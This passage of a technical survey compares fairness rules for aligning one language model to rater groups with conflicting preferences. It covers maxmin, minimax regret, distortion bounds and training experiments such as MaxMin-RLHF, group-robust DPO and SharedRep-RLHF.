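Mixing helps maxmin because B is worse off under R and A is worse off under S, so each policy offsets the other's weakness. The 0.1-to-0.9 rule picks the same mixture as maxmin, but the rules with narrower weight ranges still pick single policies, Q for 0.2 to 0.8 and P for 0.3 to 0.7. Allowing mixtures shrinks the range of lower limits for which R is the sole choice from 0.09–0.17 to 0.154–0.167.

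*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes this preference for mixing as a way to hedge against ambiguity. With groups, the value of mixing depends on whether the developer measures fairness before or after the draw. The fourth column of the table shows the score before the draw, found by averaging each group's utility over the draws and then applying the rule. The fifth shows the score after the draw, found by applying the rule to each policy that might be drawn and then averaging the results. A mixture measured after the draw can't score better than the best policy in it, because the mixture's score is an average of its policies' scores.

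How often the developer draws also matters. If the developer draws once, before release, everyone gets R or everyone gets S until the next version. Under S, group A is stuck with 18 points, and having had a chance at 40 does little to help it. If the developer draws again for every response, each group's average over thousands of conversations will be very close to 19.7, so the groups end up nearly equal. That equality means less to someone who asks a single question about a diagnosis and gets whichever kind of answer is drawn.

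Siddique and colleagues argue for averaging each group's rewards first, because averaging a nonlinear fairness score cannot guarantee fair treatment. Training methods, though, commonly combine the groups' rewards for each response separately, as Srewa and colleagues do, which amounts to judging fairness after the response is drawn. Suppose one response gives the two groups 10 and 0, another gives 0 and 10, and a compromise gives both 4. Alternating between the first two gives each group 5 on average, more than the compromise does. But a log-sum-exp with $\theta=1$, applied to each response, scores the lopsided responses at 0.7 each and the compromise at 4. Training on it would push the model toward the compromise, which may suit users who dislike unpredictable answers, but maxmin over average utilities ranks alternating higher.

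### Softening regret

Regret rules can also be moved toward the average. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026), in *Leave No One Undermined*, first released in 2025, raise each group's regret to a power $\alpha$ and minimise the average:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\sum_g w_g\,\big[U_g^*-U_g(\pi)\big]^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\ge 1.$$

A power of 1 gives the same choice as maximising average utility. As the power rises, the largest regret gets more weight, and in the limit the rule becomes minimax regret.

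Their problem is close to the developer's, since a planner must set one policy for groups it may not treat differently. They use results from a German mentoring programme that improved the job prospects of adolescents from poorer backgrounds but harmed those of better-off participants. The planner can't select by background, so it can only decide what fraction of all adolescents to mentor.

| Power | Fraction mentored | Regret, poorer group | Regret, better-off group | Average regret |
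|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

These figures imply that under full minimax regret the planner would mentor about 75%, and regret would be roughly 0.16 for both groups. Kitagawa and colleagues prove that the best policy treats only a fraction of people whenever the power is above 1 and the groups that the planner can't separate need opposite treatments. They present the power as a measure of aversion to unequal regret, which differs from aversion to unequal welfare. For example, the maxmin mixture of R and S gives both groups 19.7 points, but A's regret is 80.3 and B's is 0.3.

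In the running example with equal weights, the share of responses drawn from P is 100% at a power of 1, 85% at 2, 73% at 3 and 53% in the limit, with the rest drawn from Q. B, the group with less to lose, never gets more than 5.8 points, so the power makes little difference to it. Without random draws, the power makes no difference, because P is best at every power. For relative regret, the two groups' regrets add up to 0.8 under Q, R and any mixture of the two. These options therefore tie at a power of 1, and any higher power selects the mixture of two thirds Q and one third R. Softening regret doesn't solve its other problems, since the benchmark still depends on the menu and absolute regret still needs a common unit.

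### Who sets the number

The main objection to all these rules is that each depends on a number that doesn't come from the ratings (a range of weights, a value of $\theta$ or a power). With identical data, one developer could choose P and another R without either making a mistake. One reply is that the extremes also fix this number, since the equal-weight average sets the lower limit at 0.5 and maxmin sets it at 0, and the ratings don't support either value any more than 0.1.

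The reply is right, but each extreme satisfies an axiom that the rules in between generally don't. The equal-weight average satisfies column linearity, and maxmin satisfies column duplication. With equal weights and 80% on the worst-off group, splitting B into four identical groups changes the choice from R to S. A developer can prevent this by setting $\mu$ according to the groups' sizes, because splitting a group then splits its weight. This gives up symmetry between groups of different sizes, which seems a small loss.

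Data can also settle part of the question when the developer is unsure who the users will be. Halpern and Leung give each candidate distribution a weight between 0 and 1, multiply its expected regret by that weight, and minimise the largest product. As observations arrive, each weight becomes the likelihood of the data under that candidate, divided by the highest likelihood under any candidate. Suppose A's share of users is either 50% or 80%, and eight of the first ten users belong to A. The weight on 50% falls to 0.15. If 80 of the first 100 belong to A, it falls to about four in a billion, and the rule is in effect an average that uses the right shares. This works only if the mix of users stays stable.

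No amount of such data can determine how much each group *should* count. Klibanoff and colleagues criticise weight sets for mixing the two questions, since a wider set might mean that someone knows less or is more cautious. Nehring (2016) makes a related complaint that in theories based on choices alone, aversion to ambiguity tends to hide the ambiguity itself. The smooth model separates the two, and $\varphi$ no longer affects the choice once $\mu$ puts all its probability on one weighting. A developer who has counted a million users and still uses a range of 0.1 to 0.9 is therefore expressing a view about how much priority the worst-off group deserves.

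Strzalecki shows how to measure $\theta$ from someone's choices between bets on known and unknown urns. Suppose utility is proportional to money and each bet pays $100. If a person values the bet on the known urn at $50 and the bet on the unknown urn at $45, $\theta$ is about 250. If a dollar counts as one point, this $\theta$ leads to P. The choice would move to Q only if the person valued the unknown bet at $31 or less. But this method measures how much people dislike unknown odds when their own money is at stake, which is a poor guide to how much A should give up for B.

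A more direct approach is to ask how many points the better-off group should be willing to lose for each point the worse-off group gains. The answer doesn't have to be exact. In the running example, without random draws, a rate below 3.75 selects P, a rate between 3.75 and 5 selects Q, a rate between 5 and 10 selects R, and a higher rate selects S. Someone who favors a rate of six and someone who favors nine would both release R.

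## What learning theory adds about noisy and small groups

So far the rules have used a finished table of utilities, but in practice a developer has to estimate the table from a limited number of ratings. Some of the ratings are careless, and a small group supplies few of them. Under maxmin, noise can make a group look badly served when it isn't. Regret also depends on each group's optimum, which is hard to estimate from a small group's ratings.

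### Noise that looks like bad service

The usual counterpart of maxmin in machine learning is distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the largest average loss over the groups. Some loss is unavoidable, because no model can predict a coin toss. Agarwal and Zhang use a small example to show how this unavoidable loss can determine which model is chosen. A model has to guess the same number for two groups. In the quiet group the true value is always 0.1. In the noisy group it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean is 0.5. The loss is the squared difference between the guess and the true value, and only two guesses are available.

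| Guess | Loss, quiet group | Loss, noisy group | Largest loss | Regret, quiet group | Regret, noisy group | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | **0.03** |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | **0.26** | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

The noisy group's loss is the squared distance from its mean plus a variance of 0.25 that no guess can reduce. Regret subtracts this variance, because the loss of the group's best guess includes it too. The worst-loss rule picks 0.6, where the largest regret is 0.21. Minimax regret picks 0.3, where the largest regret is 0.03. This is the better guess overall, since it is 0.2 from each group's mean.

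If the model may guess any number, the worst-loss rule picks 0.5, the noisy group's mean. The quiet group's loss there is only 0.16, so it doesn't affect the choice. The worst-regret rule picks 0.3, where both groups have a regret of 0.04.

The same thing happens when the loss measures how badly a model predicts raters' choices. Suppose group A picks response 1 over response 2 95% of the time, and group B picks it 40% of the time. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice, and its average can't be lower than 0.20 for A or 0.67 for B. The worst-loss rule predicts 50%, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69, 0.49 above A's minimum and 0.02 above B's. Minimising the largest excess over a group's minimum instead gives a prediction of 70%, which puts both groups 0.20 above their minimums.

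The basic method of Ramesh and colleagues minimises the largest group loss of this kind. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that a group whose loss is below the maximum can still have a loss far above the lowest it could achieve.

Noise also distorts maxmin over utilities. If the developer sets each group's zero at its worst response, noisy answers shrink all of the group's fitted utilities toward zero, so the group looks badly off under every policy. Absolute regret errs in the other direction because the noisy group's losses look small, as in the earlier case where B's raters answered ten times as noisily as A's. Subtracting a group's unavoidable loss therefore doesn't show how much its members care.

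### Why regret needs more from a small group

Agarwal and Zhang also bound how far the regret rule can go wrong when it works from a sample. They treat each group as a reweighting of the pooled data. If group $g$ supplies a share $p_g$ of the $n$ ratings, its own ratings get a weight of $1/p_g$ and everyone else's get zero. Putting those weights into their bound gives, with high probability and for every group at once,

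$$\text{regret}_g(\hat f)\;\le\;\min_f\max_h\,\text{regret}_h(f)\;+\;\max_h\,O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{p_h n}}+\frac{d}{p_h n}\right).$$

Here $\hat f$ is the model that the rule picks from the sample, and $d$ measures how flexible the class of models is. The first term on the right is the best anyone could do with perfect knowledge. The second is the sampling error, where $p_h n$ is the number of ratings from group $h$. A group with 1% of 10,000 ratings has 100, so its main error term is ten times what it would be if all 10,000 came from that group. The bound takes the maximum over groups, so every group's guarantee is as loose as the smallest group's.

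Maxmin needs only an estimate of what each group gets from each candidate policy. Regret also needs an estimate of the most each group could get, and both estimates come from the same few ratings. If each estimate can be off by up to $e$, the regret can be off by up to $2e$.

The estimate of a group's optimum also tends to be too high, because it is the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose ten policies on the menu are each worth 20 points to group B, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest estimate will average about 26, though the true optimum is 20. In the running example, relative regret switches from Q to R once B's optimum passes 25, so this error would typically change the choice even if the developer knew exactly what B gets from Q and R. With sixteen times as many ratings, the highest estimate averages 21.5 and the choice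 stays at Q. Regret can therefore favour a group merely because the group is small. A developer can remove the upward bias by choosing the group's best policy with half of its ratings and scoring that policy with the other half, though this leaves even fewer ratings for each step.

The two errors can also cancel, because regret is the difference between the chosen model's loss and that of the group's best model, and a careless rating raises both. For squared loss and a convex class of models (one that contains every average of its members), Agarwal and Zhang prove that the sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ if some model has almost no regret for any group. They also give a case in which the worst-loss rule's error, measured by its own objective, shrinks no faster than about $1/\sqrt n$. At 10,000 ratings, ignoring constants, these rates give 0.0001 and 0.01. But their bound also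 contains a term proportional to $\sqrt{\text{regret}_\star/n}$, where $\text{regret}_\star$ is the lowest worst-group regret any model can achieve. When groups really conflict, $\text{regret}_\star$ is well above zero, and the bound shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

To stop the smallest group from loosening everyone's guarantee, Agarwal and Zhang propose dividing each group's regret by a scale that grows as its data become scarcer:

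$$\min_f\max_g\;\frac{\text{regret}_g(f)}{c_g}.$$

Each group's sampling error then depends on its own number of ratings. This works well if one model is best for all the groups, but if the groups conflict, rescaling hurts the small group. In the version for squared loss, $c_g$ is $1/p_g$, so the rule multiplies each group's regret by its share of the data. Suppose the quiet group in the guessing example supplies 1% of the data and the model may guess any number. Rescaling moves the guess from 0.30 to 0.46, which raises the quiet group's regret from 0.04 to 0.13 and lowers the noisy group's to about 0.001. In the general version, $c_g$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{p_g}$, which still multiplies a 1% group's regret by about a tenth. A developer who chose minimax regret to protect small groups would lose much of that protection by rescaling the regrets.

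### Borrowing ratings from other groups

Another remedy for scarce ratings is to let groups learn from each other. Mukherjee and colleagues compare two ways to estimate group rewards, assuming that each reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with a vector of coefficients $\theta_g$. If the developer fits a separate reward model to each group's $n_g$ comparisons, a known result bounds the error, up to constants and a small regularisation term, by

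$$\|\hat\theta_g-\theta_g\|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n_g}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The distance on the left gives little weight to features that rarely differed between the responses the group compared, so the group's reward for those features may be badly wrong.

SharedRep-RLHF, the method Mukherjee and colleagues propose, assumes that all groups draw on the same $K$ traits, where $K$ is usually much smaller than $d$. Each trait is a list of $d$ coefficients, and a group's reward is a weighted average of the traits. The method learns the traits from the pooled data, and only the weights differ between groups. Mukherjee and colleagues state that the error for every group then shrinks with the total number of comparisons $N$ instead of $n_g$. For a group with 1% of the data, that would make the error bound ten times tighter.

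This cannot hold in general, because it would apply even to a group that supplied no ratings, and the data would not show which traits that group values. The gap is in the proof, where Mukherjee and colleagues use a single error vector for all the groups, although each group has its own.

Sharing can still help a great deal. With 1,000 features and five traits, the developer has to estimate only four numbers from a small group's ratings instead of 1,000, because the group's five trait weights add up to 1. The benefit depends on whether the group's values are a blend of traits that also show up in other groups' ratings. If only the small group cares about some trait, the developer still has to learn it from that group's few ratings.

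Training with the KL penalty for each group alone would produce a separate policy for each group. According to another lemma in the same paper, the group with the lowest reward under maxmin, and so the one maxmin serves, is the group whose separate policy has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability most evenly over responses. Groups that answer erratically or disagree internally have fitted rewards that differ little between responses. If the reference model also spreads its probability fairly evenly, such rewards lead to a high-entropy policy. Under the lemma, maxmin would therefore serve the noisiest group.

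The lemma isn't true of rewards in general, however. Suppose group B gets a reward of 1 from either of two responses, while group A gets 1 from the first and 0 from the second. If the reference model gives both responses equally often, B's policy has the highest possible entropy, yet B is never worse off than A. The proof leaves out the normalising term $\log Z_g$, which contained the missing constant earlier, and replaces one kind of entropy with another. The lemma is a reasonable rule of thumb when every group's worst response scores zero, because flat rewards are then low.

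Mukherjee and colleagues use the lemma to calculate how many ratings are enough to find the worst-off group. Part of that total grows roughly as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the entropy gap between the worst-off group and the group closest to it, so halving the gap multiplies that part by about 16. Even apart from the problem with the lemma, this probably overstates how many ratings maxmin needs. If two groups are almost equally badly off, confusing them hardly changes the lowest utility. The minimum of several estimates can't be off by more than the largest error among them.

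### What comparisons hide even with unlimited data

More ratings don't solve every problem, because comparisons don't show how much people care. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average utility is lost as a result, assuming a developer has an endless supply of anonymous comparisons, one per person. They measure the loss by distortion, a term from voting theory for the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility achieved.

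The same ratio can describe a single group. If a group's distortion is $D=U_g^*/U_g(\pi)$, then

$$\text{relative regret}=\frac{U_g^*-U_g(\pi)}{U_g^*}=1-\frac1D.$$

A distortion of 1 means no regret, and a distortion of 2 means the group loses half of its optimum. In the running example, policy Q has a distortion of 1.43 for A and 2 for B. Minimising the largest relative regret is the same as minimising the largest distortion of any group.

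Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that everyone prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$. The sharpness $\kappa$ is the same for all users, so the model simply assumes the common zero and unit that ratings can't supply. They prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$F(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

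when there are many possible responses.

| Sharpness $\kappa$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion anyone can guarantee | As relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 0.52 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 0.80 |

More reliable raters make the guarantee worse because their choices give less information about how much better one response is than the other. How often raters mistakenly choose the worse response shows how small the difference is, so raters who never make that mistake reveal only which response is better.

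The proof uses a minority with a lot at stake. At $\kappa=4$, suppose 17% of raters get a utility of 1 from response $a$ and nothing from any other response. The other 83% get nothing from $a$ and 0.1 from every other response. Response $a$ wins 98% of the minority's comparisons and 40% of the majority's, or 50% overall. Every other pair is also split 50–50, so a developer can't distinguish $a$ from the rest using the pooled data. Yet its average utility is 0.17, compared with 0.083 for any other response. Group labels would reveal the difference, and collecting several comparisons from each person might too. But Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any voting rule that gives no more than an even share of the probability to a response that loses head-to-head against every other. RLHF and many standard voting rules meet that condition, and a slight change to the example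 makes $a$ such a response.

One method achieves the best possible guarantee. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other policy allowed by the KL limit. To see why this is enough, let $\ell=(\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12)/\kappa$. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\kappa(u-v))-\tfrac12\;\le\;\kappa\left(\tfrac14u-\ell v\right).$$

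Let $u$ be a person's utility from the Nash policy and $v$ their utility from the policy with the highest average utility. The left side is at least zero when averaged over everyone, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. The highest average utility is therefore at most $1/(4\ell) = F(\kappa)$ times the Nash policy's average utility.

RLHF and DPO do worse. Without a KL limit, their distortion is at least close to $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, and at most $F(\kappa)^2$. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. For example, suppose $\kappa=10$ and there are three responses. Nearly every rater gets utility 1 from $c$, 0.1 from $a$ and 0 from $b$, while one rater in 5,000 gets 1 from $b$ and 0 from the others. Against $c$, response $b$ wins about 25 comparisons in 100,000 and $a$ wins about 22. If almost every comparison involves $c$, the reward model ranks $b$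 above $a$. If the reference model also hardly ever produces $c$, the KL limit keeps the policy from using it, and RLHF favours $b$, which benefits only one rater in 5,000 and has one five-hundredth of $a$'s average utility.

The example requires raters to judge responses very unlike those the reference model gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards before tuning the policy. If the compared responses come from the reference model, the distortion grows only in proportion to $\kappa$, as it does for the best possible method. If they come from a different distribution, Oko and colleagues find that some loss is unavoidable but that it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Ordinary RLHF may therefore serve the average user reasonably well, but a good average does not show how the worst-served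 group fares.

### A guarantee for every group

In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues extended the guarantee to every group on a list the developer draws up in advance. The groups may overlap, so one user might be a woman, a parent and an expert. Their algorithm keeps one candidate policy per group and answers each user with a blend of the candidates for that user's groups. After each comparison, it adjusts the candidates and their weights. Training separately for each combination of groups would divide the data too finely, since ten groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations. With enough data, each group's distortion is at most $F(\kappa)$, measured against the best single policy for that group. If almost all members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

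Small groups again need many ratings, because the error depends on the number of raters in each group. Adding more groups only slightly increases the number of raters needed from each. The proven bound is very loose. With ten groups, six possible responses to one prompt, randomly chosen pairs and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 1.2 million raters from a group to guarantee that no fixed policy beats the learned one by more than 10 percentage points within that group.

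In practice the algorithm did well with far fewer comparisons. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person in the training set. Across six overlapping groups, which they chose by judgment, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the algorithm and 1.28 with Nash learning, equivalent to relative regrets of about 0.07 and 0.22. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning, which trains one policy for the whole population, left the worst group worse off than no training.

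The algorithm avoids much of the conflict between groups by relaxing the requirement that one policy serve everyone. It can answer different users differently, but it needs to know each user's groups when it answers. In the running example, a developer who could do this would give P to group A and S to group B, and neither group would have any regret.

No method can guarantee as much with a single policy. If two groups each get 1 from their own favourite response and nothing from the other's, any single policy gives at least one of them 0.5 or less, however much data the developer has. With $k$ such groups, at least one gets no more than $1/k$ of its optimum. If no utility is negative, a developer can always guarantee every group that share by drawing each response from one of the $k$ groups' favourite policies, chosen with equal probability. So the lowest relative regret a single policy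 can guarantee to every group is $1-1/k$, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten.

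## Training experiments with maxmin and regret objectives

Since 2024, several teams have trained language models on maxmin or regret objectives. Most used small models and simulated raters, and each team compared its own rule with ordinary pooled training or an earlier method of the same kind. The results suggest that a worst-case objective can help a badly served group, but they provide much less evidence about which worst-case objective to use.

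### Maximising the lowest reward

The method that most later work builds on is MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024. It doesn't need group labels, because it sorts the raters itself. It keeps one reward model per group and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's recorded choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the raters now assigned to it.

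Once the groups settle, policy training begins. In each round, the algorithm estimates the average reward that the current policy gives each group, then updates the policy to increase the lowest group's reward minus the KL penalty. The updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The worst-off group can change from one round to the next. In the running example, training that began at P would first help group B. Once A became the worse-off group, the policy would fluctuate around the mixture of R and S that gives both groups 19.7 points.

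Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with an impossibility theorem about pooled training. They define a group's alignment gap as the score of the policy trained for that group alone minus the score of the pooled policy, both measured by that group's reward. The theorem gives a lower bound on this gap, and the bound rises as the group's share of the raters falls and as the KL penalty loosens. The gap is a regret, but their training objective maximises the lowest group score, which can conflict with minimising regret. In the running example, maxmin chooses S, which leaves group A with a gap of 82, the largest in the table. The theorem is a good argument against ignoring groups, but it supports minimising regret at least as well as it supports maxmin.

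The first experiment used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to write film reviews. A majority group, with 80% of the preference data, preferred positive reviews, and a minority preferred short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while maxmin training produced positive, short ones. This was an easy test because the same review could fully satisfy both groups.

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of rater groups. GPT-4 simulated the raters. Each group had 40 raters, 30 of them for training. After four rounds of clustering, every rater was in the right group. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won for each group.

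| Pair of groups | Maxmin | Pooled, equal numbers | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
| Second | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| Third | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

Compared with the ten-to-one models, maxmin raises the worse-off group's win rate by 8.5 to 12.4 points. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe clustering raters who are evenly split between the two groups, so pooled training on equal numbers is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the gain is 5.5 points for the first pair, 0.8 for the second and 2.9 for the third. With only 50 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could explain gains of this size.

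The groups' preferences also conflict only partly. If they were exactly opposed, every answer that beat the original model's for one group would lose for the other, and the two win rates would add up to 100%. Under maxmin they add up to between 110% and 118%. Much of the training therefore improved answers for both groups, so the results provide little evidence of how maxmin handles a trade-off between them.

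### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues also published in 2024, applies the worst-case idea directly to DPO and has no separate reward model. It requires group labels. The algorithm gives each group a weight and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a group with probability proportional to its share of the data, then draw one of its comparisons.
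2. Compute the model's loss on that comparison and divide it by the group's share of the data, so that small groups are not at a disadvantage.
3. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times this adjusted loss, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
4. Update the model on the comparison, in proportion to the group's new weight divided by its share.

A group that keeps producing high losses gains more and more influence on training. If the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is when training changes only the model's last layer, the gap between the model's worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of training steps.

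Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name or number to the prompt, so the model can learn to answer each group differently. This matters a great deal for comparing rules, because a flexible enough model could in principle give every group its own best policy, as in the earlier case where P goes to group A and S to group B. The worst-case weights would then help with groups that are hard to learn or have little data, and wouldn't be needed to decide which group gives way.

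For their main test, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,554 survey questions that records what share of people in each country chose each answer. The groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected one was another answer chosen at random. They used a variant of DPO called identity preference optimisation, which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one to keep the policy from putting too much probability on one answer.

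Over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-group loss than the ordinary version and predicted the worst group's choices more accurately. The algorithm put most of its extra weight on the second and fifth groups, which the model already predicted poorly before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so a developer who gave extra weight only to small groups would not have given any to Japan.

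This dataset also avoids the main weakness of worst-loss rules, which is that a noisy group can look badly served. The labels always follow a country's most popular answer, so a country split 51 to 49 produces labels as consistent as those of a country split 95 to 5, and no group has a loss that the model can't remove.

Ramesh and colleagues also ran a simulation with two groups and 300 comparisons. They compared their robust method with ordinary training and with a version that weights each comparison inversely to the size of its group. One measure was regret, the reward lost by taking the model's preferred action instead of the group's best action, for whichever group lost more. The robust method isn't designed to minimise regret, but it did better on this measure than both alternatives, especially when the groups differed in both size and preferences. They add that the method has little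 to offer when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

### Minimising the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues presented their regret method at the AISTATS conference in May 2026. The method has two stages. The first stage, EM-DPO, sorts raters into types and trains one policy for each. MaxMin-RLHF puts each rater in exactly one group, but EM-DPO gives each rater a probability of belonging to each type. For rater $i$ and type $k$, the probability is

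$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice }j\text{ of rater }i)}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice }j\text{ of rater }i)},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of type $k$ in the population and $P_k$ is the probability that type $k$'s policy implies for the choice. Suppose there are two equally common types, and a rater makes three choices that each have a probability of 0.7 under the first type and 0.4 under the second. The rater then belongs to the first type with a probability of 84%. The algorithm retrains each policy by DPO with these probabilities as weights, updates the shares, and repeats. Soft assignment of this kind is useful when raters answer only a few questions, since an early mistake doesn't put all of a rater's data in the wrong group.

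The second stage combines the policies into one. The direct approach would treat training as a game in which the policy tries to lower the regrets while an opponent shifts weight to the type with the largest. This requires sampling from the policy at every step and scoring the samples with every single-type policy, which takes a lot of memory and computing time. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore tested a lighter version. It starts with equal weights $w_k$ on the types and repeats the following steps:

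1. Give each rater's comparisons the weight $\sum_k w_k\gamma_{ik}$.
2. Train the shared policy by weighted DPO on 250 batches of comparisons.
3. Sample responses from the policy and estimate each type's regret from the log-ratios, which avoids the need for rewards.
4. Multiply each $w_k$ by $e^{0.01R_k}$, where $R_k$ is the regret of type $k$, and rescale.

When the types have equal weights, every rater counts the same because each rater's probabilities add up to 1. The first round is therefore ordinary DPO, and later rounds give more weight to the types with the most regret. With the published settings, this shift is small. If one type's regret stayed at 3.18 for all 20 rounds and the others' stayed at zero, that type would end up with about 1.9 times the weight of each other type. The update as printed leaves out the previous round's weight, which would keep the ratio from ever exceeding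 1.03. Either way, the lighter version can move only a little way toward the full worst-case rule.

A third version needs no further training. It draws each response from one of the single-type policies, using the best probabilities, which it finds by solving a small game. In the running example, it could mix only P and S, the two groups' favourites. It would use S 18% of the time, for a largest regret of 14.8. Mixing P and Q would lower that to 14.2, but Q would not be available because it is neither group's favourite.

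Chidambaram and colleagues tested the lighter version on Mistral 7B, an open model. Their first dataset used GlobalOpinionQA to simulate 1,500 raters, of whom 15% were from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each rater answered 32 questions with probabilities that matched their country's survey results. The second dataset was the personality data described earlier, in which two of the three personalities are exact opposites. The baselines were ordinary DPO on the pooled data and uniform sampling, which draws each response from a randomly chosen single-type policy. The table shows each inferred type's regret, with each method's largest regret on each dataset in bold.

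| Dataset and type | Regret method | Ordinary DPO | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, type 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 2.84 |
| Survey, type 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Survey, type 3 | **1.73** | **3.18** | **3.54** |
| Survey, type 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personality, type 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.98 |
| Personality, type 2 | **3.44** | **4.14** | **6.26** |
| Personality, type 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.44 |
| Personality, type 4 | 1.74 | 1.46 | 4.80 |

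Compared with ordinary DPO, the regret method cut the largest regret by 46% on the survey data but by only 17% on the personality data. Chidambaram and colleagues' description of the personality regrets as almost halved holds only against uniform sampling, which does worse than ordinary DPO on both datasets. The personality results also show a small trade-off, since the fourth type's regret rose from 1.46 to 1.74.

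The table measures regret against inferred types, not against the simulated raters' true rewards, because its benchmark policies come from the method's own first stage. The personality data have three types of rater, but the table has four because the tuning procedure selected four. The regret method's settings add up to 160,000 comparisons, more than three passes through the 48,000 pairs in the survey data, while the first stage's settings specify one pass. If the ordinary baseline also had one pass, longer training might explain part of the improvement.

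The survey data contain little conflict. Separate models trained on each country's labelled data predicted 70% to 78% of choices, and one pooled model predicted 68% to 75%. The pooled model was never more than 2.5 points worse for any country. It was slightly better for Mexico, at 75.4% against 73.8%, although Chidambaram and colleagues identify Mexico as the type with the largest regret. Mexico's regret of 3.18 therefore doesn't mean that pooled training misjudged what Mexicans prefer. It probably also reflects how far the single-type policy had moved from the reference model, which affects the size of the log-ratios.

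### When the worst-off group is small

Mukherjee and colleagues tested how MaxMin-RLHF performs when the minority supplies little data by repeating the film-review experiment with minority shares from 1% to 20%. The minority's score fell as its share shrank, and it came close to the majority's only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data. The estimation bounds predict this problem. Maxmin can give a group all the weight in training, but that doesn't help if the group's reward model is wrong.

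SharedRep-RLHF keeps the maxmin objective but builds each group's reward from the common traits described earlier, which it learns from everyone's ratings. The groups are known in advance.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on two tasks. For film reviews, they used GPT-2 again but changed the groups. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority's score was 70% positivity and 30% brevity. For grade-school maths problems, they used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Correctness made up 20% of both groups' scores. The other 80% was brevity for the majority and "socraticity", or how much an answer relies on guiding questions, for the minority. The table shows the minority's average score.

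| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | **0.69** | 0.24 | **0.31** |
| 5% | 0.63 | **0.69** | 0.14 | **0.29** |
| 10% | 0.65 | **0.71** | 0.19 | **0.29** |
| 15% | – | – | **0.32** | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | **0.72** | **0.30** | 0.27 |

A model trained by maxmin on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths, and both methods fall short of those scores. Mukherjee and colleagues also count how often each method's answer beats that model's by the minority's standards. SharedRep-RLHF's largest gain over MaxMin-RLHF is on maths at a 5% minority share, where it wins 25% of the time and MaxMin-RLHF wins 5%. Neither method wins as many as a third of these comparisons in any setting.

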